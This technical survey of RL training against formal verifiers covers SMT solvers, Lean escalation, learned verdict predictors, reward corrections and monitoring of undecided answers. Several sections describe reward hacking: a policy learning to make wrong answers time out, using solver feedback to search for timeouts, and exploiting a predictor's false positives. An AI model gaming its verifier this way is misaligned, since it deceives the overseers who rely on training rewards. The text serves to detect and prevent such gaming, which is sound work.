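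*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) searches for safety certificates of the same kind. Its verifier agent, itself a language model, responds to failures with "solver switching or adaptive timeout adjustments". That flexibility suits a search that stops at the first valid certificate. In training, it would let a language model decide how much time each answer gets, so two equally good answers could earn different rewards. A fixed schedule, such as 10 seconds and then 60 seconds with a new seed, is safer. Neither system trains its model on the verdicts, so their results show which obligations each method can settle, but not how a policy would respond to being scored that way.

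The slowest checks determine how long retries take. In Milikic and colleagues' Lean project, about 36 of the 1,024 attempts in a training step timed out, and about three of those were still running after 600 seconds. Retrying them all before the update would add the full 600 seconds to nearly every step, lengthening it from 1,050 seconds to about 1,650. About 19 more correct proofs per step would then be rewarded. More processors wouldn't shorten the wait much, since the project's 64 Lean workers can already run all 36 checks at once.

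A version that uses less compute retries no-verdict cases only in groups without a proof, where a proof found on retry gives a strong training signal to a group that had none. A slow proof is then rewarded only if the solver proved nothing else in the group on the first attempt, so some preference for fast proofs remains.

When u = 0, retries reduce the harm to slow, correct programs and give the policy no reason to time out. When u is positive, the policy can still earn it by finding queries that outlast the longer limit, and such queries exist. In the earlier example with an unspecified n, no number of instances of the neighbour form is enough to settle the query.

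### A second solver

Different solvers fail on different queries, so a harness can pass whatever Z3 leaves undecided to cvc5 and accept a proof from either. If one solver returns a proof and the other a counterexample for the same query, one of them has a bug, so an engineer should investigate and the answer should be left out of the update. The extra computation is moderate because cvc5 runs only on the undecided queries.

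A second solver also has to accept those queries, and it may not. One candidate in LLM2Cert's paper produces four obligations. cvc5 proves the first, and Z3 proves the second and third. The fourth contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices don't support. The solver dReal supports cosines but needs finite bounds on the variables, and the problem has none. That leaves cvc5, which times out after 30 seconds. In the earlier conversion of Komodo's queries, cvc5 solved about 14%, which suggests that a second solver may recover little from Dafny's queries without a good deal of work on the translation.

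Making the query easier for the second solver can produce a verdict without proving the exact claim. Taheri and colleagues' agent replaces functions such as the cosine with polynomial approximations when necessary. dReal can answer that a query is satisfiable within a small tolerance, which neither proves nor refutes the exact claim, so LLM2Cert treats that answer as unresolved. When Cao and colleagues rechecked 19 certificates that other tools had verified under their own, sometimes relaxed, conditions, only 11 passed under the exact ones. A reward based on the original checks would have counted the other eight as passes without an exact proof, and a policy could learn to produce more like them.

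When the queries are exact, adding a second solver stops a model from benefiting from quirks that affect only one solver, such as variable names that happen to keep one version of Z3 from reaching a verdict. The model can still benefit from multiplying variables together or stating quantifiers badly, because both solvers have trouble with these.

### Tests that expose wrong programs

Testing can settle an undecided case only by showing that the program is wrong. A program that violates its postcondition on any permitted input is wrong, whatever the solver returned. Taheri and colleagues test every candidate on 5,000 sampled points before they call a solver, and discard it if they find a single violation. They draw 30% of the points from the initial states, 30% from the unsafe states and 40% from the whole state space. LLM2Cert also screens its candidates on sampled points first.

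In Dafny, a harness could run the program on generated inputs that satisfy the precondition, checking the loop invariants on every pass and the postcondition at the end. This would often be faster than a solver call and could expose wrong programs that Z3 leaves undecided. Conditions that can't be executed, such as a claim about all integers, would need the solver.

If u = 0, testing doesn't change any reward, since wrong answers earn 0 either way, but it matters under the other rules. In the earlier example of omission, the policy raised its pass rate from 11% (10/90) to 33% (10/30) by making 60 rejected answers too hard for the solver to decide. If tests exposed 54 of those 60, the pass rate would be 10/84, or 12%, and the policy would gain almost nothing. The policy can still gain from wrong answers that the solver can't decide and that fail only on inputs the tests miss, such as a program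 that breaks on one rare value of a 64-bit integer.

### Escalation to a proof assistant

LLM2Cert uses Lean to try to settle obligations that SMT solvers leave unresolved. A router decides where each obligation starts and sends those that no SMT solver can express straight to Lean. Obligations sent to the solvers get 30 seconds each. An "unsat" proves the obligation, and a "sat" returns a counterexample to the model that proposed the certificate. After a timeout or an answer within tolerance, a second agent tries to write a Lean proof of the same statement, with a limit of six rounds and 900 seconds. The agent may write only the proof, not the statement, and an audit rejects placeholders and extra axioms.

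The 81 certificates contained 296 obligations. SMT solvers proved 253 of them, and the other 43 went to Lean: 13 after a timeout, 8 after an answer within tolerance, and 22 directly. The table compares this routing with each tool alone, at 900 seconds per obligation. Times are averages over the systems that each strategy verified.

| Strategy | Polynomial systems verified (of 41) | Average time | Other systems verified (of 40) | Average time |
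|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 1.7 s | 18 | 8.3 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 512 s | 34 | 638 s |
| SMT solvers, then Lean where needed | 41 | 2.5 s | 40 | 239 s |

The last row is necessarily perfect because the 81 certificates are the ones that the full system had verified. Lean proved 21 certificates that the solvers could not, all for non-polynomial systems. The solvers proved others for which the Lean agent ran out of time. In the full search over 105 systems, which includes proposing the certificates, the combination verified 81, compared with 57 for SMT solvers alone and 60 for Lean alone.

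This is slow in a training loop. The Lean agent spent an average of 407 seconds on each obligation that failed its first attempt, counting the full 900 seconds for those it never proved. If 10% of a batch of 1,024 answers each needed one such repair, each training step would add about 11.5 hours of agent time, or 11 minutes if 64 copies ran in parallel. Those copies would also compete with the policy for GPUs.

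In program verification, it is also difficult to translate a Dafny obligation into Lean without changing its meaning. JURY-RL lost many cases when translating ordinary mathematics.

Escalating unresolved cases to the Lean agent also makes that agent part of the reward. The policy learns to write proof obligations that this agent can prove, so the agent, like the solver, has to stay frozen during a training run. An answer that neither tool settles still needs a score, and failure to find a Lean proof does not prove that the answer is wrong.

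### "Unknown" as feedback

A policy that works as an agent over several turns can restate its query after the solver returns no verdict, before the answer is scored. Suppose a proof depends on an array being sorted, the agent's invariant compares each element with its neighbour, and Z3 returns "unknown". The agent adds a lemma that compares all pairs, proves it by induction and calls the verifier again. If the second call succeeds, the answer receives a reward of 1, and the first result affects the reward only through the extra turn. Ma and colleagues' agent can already do this, because it can call the verifier in each of its 20 turns.

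Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, built an agent around this kind of exchange. It translates a question into SMT-LIB, calls Z3, reads the result and revises its script until it decides to give an answer. The result can be "sat", "unsat", "unknown", a timeout or an error message. To judge a claim, the agent checks whether the premises are consistent and whether the claim and its negation are each compatible with them. The outcome falls into one of five classes:

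- the premises contradict each other;
- the premises imply the claim;
- the premises rule the claim out;
- the claim is possible but doesn't follow;
- unresolved, which includes "unknown", timeouts, solver failures and scripts with errors.

The fourth class, like the label Unknown in the logic tasks described earlier, requires two "sat" answers, so a timeout can't be mistaken for it.

The same separation applies to the choice of training data. Ganguly and colleagues sampled many attempts from a teacher model and kept an attempt as a demonstration only if its final answer was correct and at least one meaningful script had obtained a "real solver verdict". Presumably "unknown" doesn't count as one. They used correct answers with weaker support from the solver as the rejected half of preference pairs, which train the model to produce such answers less often. An attempt in which every query timed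 out would therefore never become a demonstration, even if its answer was right. Unresolved solver calls within an attempt carried no penalty of their own, so the agent could experiment.

After training, the 4-billion-parameter agent answered 97.0% of questions correctly, up from 85.6%, and made 2.5 calls to Z3 per attempt, down from 4.1. The training used imitation and preference pairs, not reinforcement learning on the verdicts. Ganguly and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the unresolved class.

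How well an agent can repair a failed proof depends on what the error message contains. Cao and colleagues gave their Lean agent 26 obligations whose first proof had failed. It repaired one when told only that the attempt had failed, 17 when given the raw compiler output, and 21 when given a structured report of the error, its location and the remaining goal. A bare "unknown" from Z3 resembles the first case. A policy would have more information for a repair if it also received the reason for the "unknown", the name of the assertion and the resources used on each part of the proof.

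Feedback also lets the policy search for a timeout instead of a correct program. It can submit a wrong program, receive a counterexample and rewrite the invariant until the solver times out. Without feedback, a policy could find such rewrites only by chance over many samples. A final answer that gets no verdict should therefore never earn more than one that is rejected, and the agent must not be able to rewrite the specification. An agent like Sequent-Prover also writes the premises, so it needs additional checks that its script still represents the question.

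### Predicting the verdict instead of waiting for it

Milikic and colleagues replaced slow verdicts with predictions from two language models, both trained on millions of programs that Lean had checked. The first model quickly predicts whether a proof will pass. If it predicts a pass, the second writes a copy of the proof with the goals and errors it predicts Lean will report. The system accepts the proof only if this copy contains no errors and reaches the end. Its verdicts matched Lean's on 87.8% of 68,932 attempts by other provers.

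During training, 64 Lean workers and the predictor start on each batch together. When the predictor finishes, after about 90 seconds, the harness keeps the verdicts Lean has already returned, about 43% of the total, and uses predictions for the rest. The trained prover reached a pass@1 of 62.2%, almost the same as with the 60-second limit. The running time was the same as with the 13-second limit, which gave a pass@1 of 59.8%. The prover's pass@32 was 72.4%, higher than with either limit.

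The two models in the predictor took about 730 GPU-hours to train. Each prover run then saved about 130 GPU-hours, so the total saved exceeds the training time after six runs.

The predictor could also recover rewards that a timeout withholds. Of the 463 correct proofs that Lean accepted only with the 600-second limit, it accepted 80%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the 334 wrong proofs it also accepts. Its training data contained no timeouts, so these proofs are the least like those it learned from.

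Unlike a solver, a predictor can accept a wrong proof, so training can reward the policy for producing wrong proofs that the predictor accepts. Milikic and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts accepted, at three points in training and compared the main predictor with two weaker ones. Before training, the prover's pass@1 was 53.8%.

| Predictor | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | pass@1 after one epoch (about 170 steps) |
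|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| First stage only, stricter threshold | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| Small classifier | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

A rising false-positive rate alone doesn't prove exploitation. As a prover improves, its wrong proofs may come closer to being right, which makes them harder to tell from correct ones. But the prover trained with the small classifier ended up worse than it started, as one would expect if training had reinforced the classifier's errors. The two-stage predictor's false-positive rate was still climbing at step 250, though more slowly, so a longer run might end worse than these results suggest.

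The real Lean verdicts limited the harm from wrong predictions. If Lean supplied the same share of verdicts for right and wrong attempts, about 16% of wrong attempts would have earned a reward at step 250 with the two-stage predictor, instead of 29%. A run that used this predictor for every attempt, with no Lean verdicts, reached a pass@1 of only 59.0%.

This mixture also gives the policy a reason to write proofs that are slow to check. A wrong proof that Lean checks in time always earns 0, while a slow one gets a second chance with the predictor. If the policy had exploited this, Lean's share of the verdicts should have fallen, but there was no sign of that in the run with the two-stage predictor, where it stayed between 42.8% and 43.7%. The incentive was probably weak, because more than half of the attempts went to the predictor anyway, and which ones did depended partly on their place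 in the queue. If only timeouts went to the predictor, a policy with few correct proofs would have more to gain from slowness.

None of the SMT-based systems described so far uses such a predictor. A predictor for Dafny would need labels for the undecided programs, from long solver runs or from Lean. Without those labels, it would learn only which programs are easy for Z3.

### Correcting the reward for missed proofs

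Another approach leaves individual answers unsettled and adjusts the reward for the average rate of error. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier by two numbers, the share ρ₀ of wrong answers that it accepts and the share ρ₁ of correct answers that it fails to accept. If $\tilde r$ is the reward from the verifier, their *backward correction* replaces it with

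$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

On average, $\hat r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a sound solver and u = 0, ρ₀ is 0, so the corrected reward for each proof is 1/(1 − ρ₁). In the example group of eight, the solver proves two of the three correct answers, so ρ₁ = 1/3 and the reward for each proof is 1.5. The average reward rises from 2/8 to 3/8, the true share of correct answers.

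But the correction doesn't identify which of the other six answers was correct, and ordinary GRPO cancels it, as it cancels any factor common to the whole group. Cai and colleagues point this out and use the corrected value without dividing it by the group's standard deviation.

Their *forward correction* needs only ρ₁. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by ρ₁ and the update for every other answer by ρ₁ − 1. In the example, each proved answer gets a weight of +0.33 and each of the other six gets −0.67. The weights of the three correct answers cancel (0.33 + 0.33 − 0.67 ≈ 0), so the net effect comes from the negative weights on wrong answers, which move the policy toward correct ones.

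This works only if answer 6 resembles answers 1 and 2. If it uses a style that the solver can't handle, the update makes that style less likely and the style of the other two more likely, and these changes don't cancel out. The corrections assume that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Cai and colleagues show that when it also depends on something else about the answer, the update contains an additional covariance term that links the errors to the features the policy is learning to change.

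In the earlier example with two styles, the solver decides 95% of plain answers and 60% of elaborate ones. If decidability doesn't depend on correctness within a style, and the policy uses both styles equally, the solver misses about 25% of correct answers.

| | Plain | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average reward with u = 0 | 0.475 | 0.42 |
| After correction with the overall rate | 0.64 | 0.56 |
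| After correction with a separate rate for each style | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Dividing both rewards by the solver's overall decision rate raises them by the same factor, so training still favours the plain style, which is wrong more often. Using a separate rate for each style would rank the two correctly, but the designer would have to know the relevant styles in advance and keep measuring rates as new styles appear during training. If the solver decides only 5% of cases in some style, each proof in that style would count 20 times, making the reward very noisy.

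Cai and colleagues tested a case that breaks their assumption by making the verifier miss 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on uncorrected rewards, and 31.2% and 31.9% after training with the two corrections. The gain is large, but the corrected runs also drop GRPO's usual normalization, so the estimated error rates may not account for all of it. The scores also don't show whether the policy moved toward the formats with fewer verifier errors.

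In a second experiment, a rule-based checker scored the answers, and a small language model rechecked some of those it rejected. Also accepting the answers that the small model approved gave a lower average score than the rules alone for three of the four trained models. Using the same rechecks to estimate ρ₁ for the forward correction gave the best average for all four. For the largest trained model, the scores were 41.1% with the rules alone, 39.3% with the small model's approvals added, and 43.1% with the correction. Using a fallible second check directly as a reward can therefore make results worse. A longer solver run avoids this problem because its proofs are sound.

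Random errors may need little correction. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted rewards at random while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. At error rates of up to 20%, the average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of a run with clean rewards, though their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. They add that the error rate alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Timeouts caused by a busy machine are the kind of error they tested, unlike timeouts caused by a habit of the policy.

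Re-checks can correct the reward without assuming independence. For example, the harness could pick one in ten undecided answers at random, check each with a much longer limit, and give a reward of 10 if the solver proves it. All other undecided answers earn 0. A correct answer that is provable within the longer limit then earns 1 on average, and a wrong one always earns 0, whatever its style. This gives the policy no incentive to avoid slow proofs or to leave wrong answers undecided. However, the reward is noisier because a single answer that earns 10 dominates its group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would distort the average.

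### Monitoring the undecided answers

Whichever rule a designer chooses, the reward log can't show whether the undecided answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar result for wrong answers that a verifier accepts. The verifier could return the same results whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Training would then proceed in the same way and leave the same record, so no monitor that reads only the record could tell the two cases apart.

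With u = 1, this applies directly to undecided answers. Their proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so it doesn't cover u = 0, but the same reasoning holds because the log is the same whether the answers that timed out were right or wrong. Moya and colleagues use correctness labels from audits of some answers to adjust the update. In an experiment with a language model, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the decline.

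Monitoring an SMT-based run starts with logging the decided rate, the share of answers on which the solver reaches a verdict, for each task and training step, along with the reason for every missing verdict. The overall rate can change even when the policy does not. If the solver decides 95% of answers on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones, and the share of hard tasks in a batch grows from 20% to 50%, the overall rate falls from 90% to about 83%. Measuring the rate on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. Periodically rerunning the verifier on a set of saved answers distinguishes changes in the machine or solver from changes in the policy.

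For the second measurement, the team re-checks a random sample of undecided answers with a long limit. Suppose a run leaves undecided answers out of training, and the team takes 1,000 answers to the same tasks at step 100 and again at step 600. Each time, it re-checks 50 of the undecided ones with ten times the original limit.

| | Step 100 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved / rejected / no verdict | 300 / 600 / 100 | 350 / 250 / 400 |
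| Decided rate | 90% | 60% |
| Share correct among decided answers | 33% | 58% |
| Re-checks: proved / rejected / still no verdict | 20 / 25 / 5 | 2 / 38 / 10 |
| Share correct among settled re-checks | 44% | 5% |
| Estimated correct answers in total, at least | 340 | 366 |

The pass rate among decided answers, which this run optimizes, has risen from 33% to 58%, but the number of correct answers has barely changed. Instead, the policy has shifted its wrong answers toward ones the solver doesn't decide. At step 100, 44% of the undecided answers were correct, with a standard error of about 7 points, so they were correct about as often as the decided ones. At step 600, almost all of the undecided answers are wrong. Even if all ten that remain unsettled were correct, the share would be 24%, still far below 58%.

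If most of the 400 undecided answers at step 600 had been correct, the policy would have learned to write proofs that need more time, and the team should raise the limit. If the decided rate had also fallen on the saved answers, the team should first suspect the machine or the solver. For Dafny, many re-checks may again end without a verdict, and tests on concrete inputs can then settle part of the sample.

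Re-checks for monitoring don't have to delay training, since the team can use the results later. In Milikic and colleagues' setup, generating answers and updating the model's parameters take about 630 seconds of each step, and the Lean workers have no proofs from that step to check while the answers are being generated. Fifty of the 64 workers could each run one re-check of up to 600 seconds in that gap.
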